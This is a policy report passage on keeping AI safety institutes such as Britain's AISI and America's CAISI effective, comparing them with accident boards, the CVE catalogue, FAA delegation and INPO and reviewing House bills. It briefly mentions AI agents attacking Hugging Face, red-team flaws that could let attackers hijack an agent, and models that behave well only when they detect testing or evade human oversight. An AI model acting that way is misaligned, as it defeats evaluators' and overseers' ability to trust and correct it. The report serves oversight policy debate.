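Publishing findings matters more when public attention is low. A body that publishes can give reporters something to write about and remind legislators why it exists, whereas a secret warning can be ignored without public embarrassment. Publishing also builds the wide reputation that Carpenter thinks protects agencies. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, and CISA has been helping to build a classified system for deciding which AI models need government scrutiny. If most testing moves into such systems,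 only a few officials will be able to tell whether the work has declined.

Secrecy also slows recruitment. In September 2026, about 250 people whom CISA wanted to hire were waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). An AI institute with a similar queue would lose some of its best candidates to frontier developers, which can hire them within weeks. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who may struggle to get clearance at all.

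A body with a security mission can still publish some of its findings. The Cyber Safety Review Board published its criticism of Microsoft even though it was investigating hackers linked to a foreign state. An AI safety law could make publication the default, let officials keep dangerous details in a classified annex, and require them to disclose that the annex exists. Ministers would still control what went into the annex, so an independent reviewer with security clearance should be able to read it and object.

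### Harms without an enemy, and partners abroad

Critics of the British renaming worried that a security institute would overlook other harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, accepted that governments must address security threats. But he said that Britain still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Kyle answered that other teams would cover bias. A small institute cannot study everything, so this is reasonable if those teams have enough money and staff. However, a team elsewhere in a department may be easier to cut than a well-known institute.

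The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists. AI Now, a research group critical of the large technology companies, saw the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of advanced AI, which the group considers risky in themselves. An institute with close military ties could find it awkward to report that a model the armed forces had just bought was unreliable. But those ties might also give it a chance to find the fault before anyone relied on the model.

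The effect on foreign cooperation will depend on the partner. Kyle promised to share research with Britain's allies, and a security institute may find it easier to exchange secret results with them. CAISI's instruction to resist foreign regulation could make it a difficult partner for the EU AI Office, which enforces such regulation. Cooperation with China would be harder still. Burnham wants an international agreement on AI safety, but Chinese developers may be as reluctant to admit testers with links to British intelligence as Russian generals were to admit American contractors.

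### Loss of control as a security risk

Supporters of the security approach can reply that governments now treat loss of control as a security problem. In October 2026 the British government said it would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. Ministers are also looking at ways to identify and report near misses.

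The attack on Hugging Face in July makes this reply more convincing. No hostile government or criminal directed OpenAI's agents, but Hugging Face had to respond much as it would have to human hackers. A cyber agency would have good reason to study such an incident even if it did not care about AI safety in general.

Other failures of control would be less obvious to a security agency. A model might behave well whenever it detects a test and badly at other times, yet cause no break-in and harm no one for years. Researchers who look for such behaviour would compete for funding with colleagues who can point to a recent cyberattack. The American documents support this research less than the British ones do, because CAISI's 2025 instructions emphasise demonstrable risks and foreign adversaries.

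Official wording is also a weak guarantee that safety work will continue. FEMA was legally responsible for hurricanes throughout the years when the Department of Homeland Security's grants went mainly to counterterrorism. The British promises date from a peak of public concern, and most are still plans. A better sign would be the number of AISI staff working on loss of control each year, compared with the number working on crime and cyberattacks. If the institute published both figures, Parliament could see a shift in priorities before an accident revealed it.

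## Does reliance by industry protect a body or tame it?

Firms often defend a public body whose work they need, although they care more about the work than about the people who run the body. Their reliance does little harm if they cannot choose what the body examines or concludes. It becomes dangerous when the body also needs something that firms are free to withhold, such as engineers or early access to a product.

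### Two accident investigators

The United States has two boards that investigate accidents but cannot regulate anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and many serious ones on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which Congress modelled on the NTSB, investigates explosions and leaks at chemical plants. Each has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent. Both publish the causes of accidents and recommend changes that firms can refuse to make.

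The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts its running costs at $145 million and its staff at 416. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has a budget of about $14 million and fewer than 50 employees, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). President Trump has asked Congress to fund the NTSB in full, with an extra $42 million to move its headquarters, but he has tried six times to close the CSB.

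The White House gives two reasons for closing the CSB. Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, quotes the budget office's view that the CSB is "an unconstitutional independent agency" and does work that belongs to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The first reason cannot explain the difference between the CSB and the NTSB, because the NTSB is independent too. The second is stronger because both agencies also investigate chemical accidents, but they mainly look for broken rules. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told WTOP News that the CSB also finds causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers.

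Companies help the NTSB investigate crashes through its *party system*. The lead investigator can invite the airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and anyone else with useful expertise to help establish the facts. The board chooses all the parties except the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which always takes part by law. Parties may not send lawyers, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. They check the factual reports and can propose findings, but the board's staff do the analysis without them.

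A manufacturer that takes part learns early whether one of its components failed, and the board gets help from people who know the aircraft. But their employers may have to pay damages if the findings go against them. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted concerns about relying on experts with a stake in the outcome, and about companies lobbying officials over the wording of findings. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* concluded that the system usually works well despite the conflicts of interest. Norman Mineta, who oversaw the board as a congressman, told Salon (1999) that the parties keep one another honest because each has to convince the others. For example, an airline that blames the rudder has to convince the manufacturer, which may blame the pilots.

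The board has ruled against powerful parties long after public interest faded. In September 1994 a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh and killed all 132 people on board. Boeing argued that the evidence pointed to the crew. Four and a half years after the crash, the board concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder the wrong way, and Boeing had to redesign the valve.

A company can't stop an investigation by leaving it, either. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal crash in California because the company had published information about the crash without permission. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw. The investigation continued, since the board can examine wreckage and subpoena records. Its final report criticised the design of Tesla's driver-assistance system.

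### The chemical board's fight for money

The CSB had a much harder start. Congress created it in 1990, but Congress and two presidents then refused to fund it for seven years, according to the journalist Jeff Johnson. In 1995 an explosion at the Napp Technologies plant in New Jersey killed five workers, and unions, residents and the state's politicians demanded a proper investigator.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Chemical safety board* reported that a coalition of 79 environmental, labour and health groups joined the campaign. The groups argued that manufacturers were reluctant to give accident information to the agencies that regulated them. The new board could not punish anyone, and nobody could use its conclusions in a lawsuit. Congress provided $4 million, and the board opened in January 1998.

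By 2025 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had gained supporters in industry. When the White House proposed closing it that year, the American Chemistry Council, the main trade group for chemical companies, said it valued the board's work and wanted it to continue, according to Joselow's *White House proposes shutting down chemical safety agency*. The Chlorine Institute, which represents chlorine producers, called for full funding of the board or a comparable alternative. These statements required little of the trade groups, so they are only weak evidence of how hard companies would fight to keep the board.

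The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's legal independence did not help it much. The board says the law forbids any other agency or executive official to direct its activities. Yet in its 2026 budget request, the board asked for zero dollars and said its work duplicated that of other agencies. Barab thought the White House had imposed this wording.

Congress has rejected every attempt to close the board. In January 2026 it provided $14 million, $400,000 less than the year before, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). For 2027, Trump again proposed no funding, and a House subcommittee approved a 41% cut, to $8.2 million, Safety+Health reported. On 26 May a tank of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Eight days later the full committee approved $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical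 Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). Congress did not finish the bill in time, so the board started the fiscal year on stopgap funding.

The board is also short of members, as Trump has left three of its five seats empty. President Biden nominated the two remaining members, and their five-year terms will both end before Trump's does. Trump could therefore leave the board with no members while Congress continued to pay its staff.

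### How much does reliance explain?

Airlines need an investigator that the public trusts, because one company's crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. If an airline's own engineers cleared it of blame, few travellers would believe them. Chemical companies sell mostly to other businesses and can study many accidents themselves. They may learn a lot from the Chemical Safety Board, but a plant can reopen before the board publishes its report.

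Industry's reliance is only part of the explanation. International aviation rules oblige the United States to investigate accidents on its territory, and members of Congress fly often. The NTSB also inherited experienced investigators when it opened in 1967, so it had users from the start. The CSB had no staff for its first seven years, so nobody could come to depend on it. These differences may matter as much as industry's reliance, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

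Airlines and manufacturers rely on the NTSB to finish its investigations, but they can manage without any particular member, and their reliance has not protected the board's leaders. The White House dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 and another, Todd Inman, in March 2026. It accused Inman of misconduct, which he denies, according to *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported that Graham's retirement would leave the board with three members from October, the minimum for a quorum, unless a new member joined first.

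### A catalogue saved overnight

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. When a software maker announces a repair, its customers can use the number to check that they are fixing the right flaw. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the catalogue under a contract with CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency.

On 15 April 2025, a letter appeared on LinkedIn in which MITRE warned that its CVE contract would expire the next day, according to Government Technology. The letter alarmed security specialists. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) describes users ranging from private companies to national intelligence agencies. CISA extended the contract for 11 months that night. The Record reported that MITRE thanked industry and the worldwide cybersecurity community for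 their support.

No law required CISA to pay for the catalogue, so this is a good example of reliance protecting a programme without a statute. But the scare also led users to look for alternatives. Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025) reported that members of the catalogue's board had launched a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to make the programme more stable and independent. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that rival organisations were starting up too. If enough companies switched to one of them, they would have little reason to defend the federal contract next time. However, several catalogues with different numbers would be less useful than one, so users have a reason to keep the original going.

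The funding now looks steadier. In January 2026 the catalogue's board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to an article on longform.social. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, described the programme as fully funded. It still depends heavily on the budget of CISA, which has recently lost about a third of its staff.

Reliance seems to protect a service better against sudden closure than against slow decline. In February 2024 NIST cut back work on its National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries. Thousands of flaws were soon waiting for analysis. Many of the same companies complained, but they had no single deadline to organize around, and the backlog lasted well into the following year.

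The catalogue also relies on the industry it serves. Many software companies assign the numbers for flaws in their own products. This saves MITRE a lot of work, but it lets a company decide first whether to list an embarrassing flaw, though researchers can appeal. The FAA gave industry a much larger role in judging its own products.

### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

Boeing depends on the FAA because airlines cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified its design. The FAA also depends on Boeing. For decades it has let manufacturers' own engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf. In 2019 it told Congress that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

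Under the older system, the FAA appointed these engineers individually and dealt with them directly. In 2009 it gave Boeing an *Organization Designation Authorization*, which let the company select and manage them. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this work, overseen by an FAA office of around 45 people.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. In its final report in September 2020, the House transportation committee found that Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had known about important problems and not told the agency. For example, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, and had found the result catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees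 working on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing had made the software more powerful without telling some key FAA engineers. The FAA had also delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on, and by November 2016 Boeing was handling 79 of the 91 certification plans.

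The FAA's defenders argue that a regulator cannot review what a company hides from it. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound and that the government should improve it. A larger FAA team might still have missed the flaw, but the agency had so few people on the project that it could hardly notice when Boeing left something out.

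Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each engineer a manufacturer chooses for delegated work, and managers may not interfere with those engineers. The Act also limits how much the FAA can delegate when a safety-critical feature is new. Manufacturers must tell the agency about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

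The reform has not removed the pressure on these engineers. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised their unit to make it more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for example over pay. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA's 2027 budget request adds positions to inspect Boeing and other manufacturers, according to Broderick's *FAA Seeks Slight Funding Boost For Modernization And Safety*. Hiring more of its own staff would reduce the agency's dependence on the companies more than another rule about how company employees should behave.

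### Nuclear operators who grade one another

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years its inspectors, including engineers from other companies, spend weeks at each plant and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO is a private body and cannot close a reactor.

INPO's grades matter because one company's failures can hurt the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. Chief executives hear the grades at a private annual meeting, where a poor one is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes all reactor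 owners contribute if the damages from one accident exceed the owner's insurance.

Rees gives the example of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president later told the owner's board of directors that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO therefore had its greatest influence after the regulator had closed the plant.

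Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year two decades later. INPO probably helped reduce them, but the NRC had also become stricter, and owners had learned that reliable plants made more money. Peer inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

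INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold some INPO reports from a campaign group, partly because INPO might otherwise stop sharing them. Operators may speak more freely in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether the inspectors have become too lenient.

AI developers have some of the same reasons to watch one another, since an accident at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete much more directly than the electricity companies of 1979, most of which had regional monopolies, so a developer might gain customers from a rival's failure. Developers also have no mutual insurer that can demand inspections and no law that makes them share the cost of an accident. A private AI inspectorate would probably need both, as well as a regulator to act on its warnings.

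### Tests that developers can refuse

AISI and CAISI give developers access to testers who know about biological weapons and hostile states' hacking methods, at little cost to the developer. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate its user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also said AISI had found more than a dozen weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the two institutes' test attacks had led it to redesign one of its safeguards.

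But a developer can refuse to take part. In April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most leading developers had yet to let the British institute test their models before release. The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, that August. Under voluntary arrangements like these, the developer can decide which version of a model the testers see and how long they have it. Testers who see only an early version, or have only a few days, may miss a danger even if the developer has kept its promises.

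Developers also decide what to say about the results in their *system cards*, the reports they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, mentioned tests by both institutes but gave no detailed results. Its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, four months later, included a summary from AISI, which warned that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested. Anthropic published this finding even though it made the model's good behaviour in tests less convincing. But readers cannot tell how many unwelcome findings developers leave out unless the institutes publish their own reports.

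Suppose a test is worth $10 million to a developer because it finds flaws and reassures customers, but a damaging public finding would cost the developer $50 million in lost sales. If the chance of such a finding is *p*, the test is worth 10 − 50*p* million dollars on average, which is negative when *p* is above 20%. The developers with the most dangerous models would therefore have the strongest reason to avoid the test.

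An institute could keep those developers by reporting its findings privately. If that cut the cost of a bad result to $5 million, the test would be worth 10 − 5*p* million dollars, which is positive for any *p*. But the public and Parliament would learn less, and the institute would have less to show for its work when public attention faded. Alternatively, a government could refuse to buy untested models. If its contracts were worth $60 million to a developer, the developer would lose more by refusing a test than by taking one that was certain to go badly.

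Industry supports CAISI, but fairly cautiously. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Microsoft, asked Congress to put the American institute into law by the end of the year, but Congress did not. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill to authorize CAISI in February 2026. Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) collects statements from five supporters, but only one, the Software & Information Industry Association, is a trade group. The others are a think tank's research centre and three AI policy non-profits. The association complained that Britain's institute had ten times CAISI's staff and funding.

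The bill would have CAISI develop voluntary standards and help companies evaluate their systems, according to Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). A trade group can support that without wanting a centre that could delay a release, so its support is weak evidence that developers would defend CAISI after a finding that hurt them.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model, and the developer cannot withdraw that access. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way in September 2025. An institute could keep testing such models through a lull in public attention even if every voluntary agreement ended. But many of the most capable models are closed, and to test those an institute needs either the developer's consent or a legal right of access.

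Accident investigation may be the easiest place to introduce such a right. An AI law could let an institute demand records after a serious incident, as the NTSB can, and invite the developer's engineers to help establish the facts while its own staff wrote the conclusions. The parties to an NTSB investigation often have opposing interests, but a developer might be the only party that understands its model, so the institute should also invite victims of the incident and independent researchers.

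Routine testing before release is harder to protect. If government buyers or insurers required a test, developers would have a reason to defend the institute when public attention is low, but they would also press it for quick and favourable results. The institute would need enough testers and computing power of its own to do the work without borrowing developers' staff. Otherwise it could end up like the FAA. Boeing needed the FAA's approval, but the agency's small staff relied on Boeing's engineers to do most of the checking.

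## The American centre and the bills to put it into law

CAISI has no law of its own. President Biden's administration created it by executive decision, and President Trump's kept it under a new name. In 2026 Trump's officials removed a director and stopped the center from publishing its test results, neither of which required a vote in Congress. Two House bills would establish the center in law, which would make it harder to abolish but would not have prevented much of what happened to it in 2026.

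### Three years on executive authority

EA Crux Project traces the institute to Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST without needing a new law.

The institute survived Trump's revocation of that order in January 2025, perhaps because its money never came from the order. Congress gave the center $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget stayed flat through a change of president while AI companies' spending soared.

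The center had about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. (Transformer is a publication on AI policy, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports work on AI safety.) Of that $15 million, $5 million was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the government uses to improve its computer systems. When the loan runs out, the center will lose a third of its budget unless Congress replaces the money.

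### The center in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic, became director of CAISI, but he held the post for only four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised where he had worked. Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, which was a reasonable ground for caution. But the government could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, and most people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that makes them.

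His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a department official described his appointment as interim from the outset. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was already assessing candidates for the permanent job. In November he was still running both NIST and the centre.

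In May the centre announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them of unreleased models. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements and gave no explanation. No other outlet seems to have confirmed this, and the deletion does not show that the agreements ended. The announcement is still available on a press release service.

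The evidence for the halt to publication is stronger. Transformer dates it to June and attributes it to the administration. ABC News reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing assessments. But in late November the center's page on the NIST website still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so either the halt began after that assessment or it did not cover Chinese models at first. Publishing only the weaknesses of foreign models would suit a body that competes with China, but it would tell Americans little about the models most of them use.

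The center also seems to have had little say in the government's largest decisions about particular models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them offline. Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI tested the Anthropic model days before the controls, and Fall received a briefing on what it could do, but the outcome depended on a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* gives him a larger part, citing a Politico report that he was behind the talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access. Both accounts may be right, since he could have led those talks without having much influence on the original decision.

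Transformer concludes that CAISI "isn't under threat" but that the administration has sidelined it. In this report's terms, this is hollowing out. The center kept its budget, continued testing and still had respected staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. But it lost two directors and its public voice during the year when Americans worried most about AI. A lull in attention would be a different danger, but the center would already be weak when it came.

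### The bills, clause by clause

The House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, in June. The comparison below uses the draft of 16 June, nine days before the vote (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). Obernolte had also written a much broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It contained a clause to replace state laws on AI development with federal ones. Transformer reports that most Democrats thought the clause too sweeping, and that this nearly ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

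| | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Inside NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Director | Commerce secretary appoints one through the head of NIST, within three months of the law passing | Commerce secretary appoints one within three months of the center's opening |
| Main duties | Test American and foreign adversaries' models; offer developers voluntary agreements; publish voluntary standards | 27 duties, including testing models and licensing private auditors |
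| Money authorized | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 |
| Fees | None | From auditors and large developers |
| Special hiring powers | Up to 15 experts | No limit on numbers |
| End date | Five years after the law passes | Three years after the law passes |

H.R. 9363 would mostly write the center's present work into law. The director would have to test frontier systems for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but developers could still refuse to take part. The bill denies the director any power to make or enforce rules. Information from a developer would stay secret unless the developer agreed to release it, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate that developer. The director could choose whether to publish test results.

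The hiring clause would cover at most 15 specialists, but it could still help the center recruit. It would let the commerce secretary hire them without following the usual civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president. Michael Kratsios, Trump's senior science adviser, told Obernolte's committee in July that the center needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty", because private companies pay them far more. The vice president's salary is well below what a leading developer offers, but it would narrow the gap.

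The Great American AI Act would make the center more like a regulator. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company that develops such a model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the center, or 24 hours to tell the police if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

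Under the draft, the center would also license private *independent verification organizations* to audit developers. It would set rules on the auditors' conflicts of interest, read their reports and refer problems to the attorney general. Transformer points out that a developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The Senate bill, Young and Cantwell's Future of AI Innovation Act, also relies on voluntary standards, so it is much closer to H.R. 9363 than to the broader House draft.

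### Why $20 million is not yet $20 million

H.R. 9363 would authorize $120 million for the center over six years, twice the current rate of funding. But the appropriations committees could legally keep providing $10 million a year, which would total $60 million. Congress similarly gave Project BioShield less than it had authorized.

The sum in the bill also reflects House procedure more than any estimate of the center's needs. Obernolte told Kratsios that the right figure was probably closer to $100 million a year. Transformer reports that a House rule prevents bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for this purpose, and that the rule stopped attempts to raise the figure before anyone could formally propose them. FedScoop reports instead that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it, saying nobody could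 yet know exactly what the center would need.

The $100 million a year in the broader draft would also depend on later votes. The money would remain available until the center spent it, which would guard against a pocket rescission, but only after Congress had appropriated it.

Fees are the only income in either House text that the center could spend without an annual appropriation. It could charge auditors and large developers enough to cover its costs, and a developer could not avoid the fees by choosing another federal regulator, as banks could under the thrift system. But the director "may" set fees and does not have to, which is the same weakness as in the consumer finance bureau's funding. The director would also have to propose the fees publicly and consider comments before collecting any. If that took a year, the center would have only two years of fee income before the sunset clause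 ended its power to charge.

### Which failures the bills would prevent

Both House bills would protect the center from being abolished in a reorganisation, but only until they expire. If H.R. 9363 became law in January 2027, it would expire in January 2032. The Commerce Department could then keep the center running on executive authority, as it does now, but a secretary who wanted to close it could point out that Congress had let the law lapse.

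Starvation of funds remains possible under H.R. 9363, and the larger draft reduces the danger only if a willing director collects the fees.

The bills do surprisingly little to prevent hollowing out, the failure that CAISI has actually suffered. Neither House text gives the director a fixed term or limits the reasons for dismissal, so the White House could have removed Burns under either. Both set a deadline for appointing the first director, but not for filling later vacancies, and neither sets a minimum number of staff. Most of the duties fall on the director, so an empty post could stall them, as it did at the pandemic office. H.R. 9363 does require the commerce secretary to report annually on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages. The secretary's post is rarely vacant, so someone would have to explain the center's condition to Congress every year.

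Both texts also say the director "shall be included" in any White House interagency process on AI policy and may send findings directly to the National Security Council. That would have given Fall a formal place in the discussions about Mythos. Advisers could still have ignored him, but they would have found it harder to leave him out.

The bills offer some defence against mission drift. H.R. 9363 requires the director to evaluate American models as well as those of foreign adversaries, so a centre that tested only Chinese models would break the law. It could still test one American model a year and put the rest of its staff on Chinese ones. The bill's list of dangers also concentrates on misuse and cyberattacks and does not mention loss of control, although the director could examine it under a general power. The broader draft covers loss of control explicitly by including a model that evades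 its developer's control in its definition of catastrophic risk. But the list of 27 duties is long enough that a director who wanted to avoid offending developers could stay busy with tasks such as drawing up a list of occupations for AI training and looking at how AI could help the government catch fraud.

Capture would remain the hardest failure to detect. H.R. 9363 requires the director to consult AI developers before publishing any standard and lets developers refuse a test. It also makes publishing the results optional, so the halt to publication in 2026 would have been legal under the bill. These provisions are sensible individually, since companies know their own systems and some results are dangerous to publish. Together, though, they would let the center avoid ever embarrassing a company, and outsiders could not tell whether it had found nothing or withheld what it found.

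The Great American AI Act is stronger on this point. Developers would have to publish their own risk assessments, and the center would have to publish regular summaries of what auditors found. The draft also gives state attorneys general a way to sue developers, so a president who disliked enforcement could not stop it alone. But the attorneys general would first have to opt in under rules that the commerce secretary writes, and a hostile secretary could delay writing them. Also, if the clause on state laws stayed in force after the center closed, states might have given up their own rules in exchange for a federal body that no longer existed.

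Modest changes to H.R. 9363 would cover more of these gaps. Congress could require the secretary to fill a vacancy within a set time and to tell its committees in writing why a director had left. It could also require the center to publish a summary of every evaluation, leaving out the dangerous details. These clauses would cost little. They would matter most under an administration that had lost interest but was not hostile, because it would probably meet a clear deadline to avoid an argument with Congress.

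### Should the center stay in NIST?

One view is that CAISI should keep to standards and voluntary testing, as it does within NIST. NIST does not regulate anyone, so companies can tell it about their weaknesses with less fear of punishment. According to the May announcement, developers frequently give the center versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. They might be much less willing to share these with an agency that could refer them to the attorney general. Standards also have commercial users who want them even when AI is out of the news. For example, a company that sells AI tools to hospitals needs an accepted way to show that they are secure.

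If the centre only wrote standards, someone else would have to find out what unreleased models can do. Intelligence agencies could take over some of that work, but they would be even less likely than the centre to publish the results. Voluntary standards also did not make officials listen to the centre in June.

Some lawmakers want to move the center out of the Commerce Department. People involved in House Science Committee discussions mentioned the Departments of Energy, State and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) to Transformer as possible homes. The Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning that a profitable product is unsafe. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience of national security work. H.R. 9363 allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study whether the center should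 become a separate agency within the Commerce Department or join another of that department's agencies.

If the center left NIST, it would no longer compete with NIST's other laboratories for money, and the head of NIST would not have to run it alongside his main job. But a move probably would not have prevented the events of 2026, because the White House, which removed Burns, could also have removed the head of an office in the Energy Department. FEMA's experience after 2003 also suggests that a small body can lose money and attention to the main business of a larger security department. A move would be safest if a law first set duties that the new department could not quietly drop.

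### The position in December 2026

While these bills were pending, Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, by executive decision. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its three vice-chairs lead the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

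At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force adopted its charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study three groups of risks: cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Clayton said the members had also agreed on a way to ensure that companies kept the promises they made at the White House in September, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). ABC News reported in November that the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance. CAISI would be an obvious choice to do the monitoring because it already has agreements with several of the companies.

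The force has until February 2027 to report. Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. That is a fair description of a temporary group, though a short deadline may help if it produces decisions while people are still paying attention. The charter asks members to consider whether the law should make AI companies report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. It also asks how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the force proposes only measures that existing powers allow, the government will be able to adopt them quickly, but the next president will be able to drop them just as fast.

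The center's budget for 2027 is still uncertain. At last year's rate, the current stopgap law gives it about $2 million for the first ten weeks, and an extension to 31 March would bring the total to about $5 million. These amounts don't depend on what H.R. 9363 authorized.

H.R. 9363 will expire unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democratic majorities as at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A new version could well provide more money. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, said in June that she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

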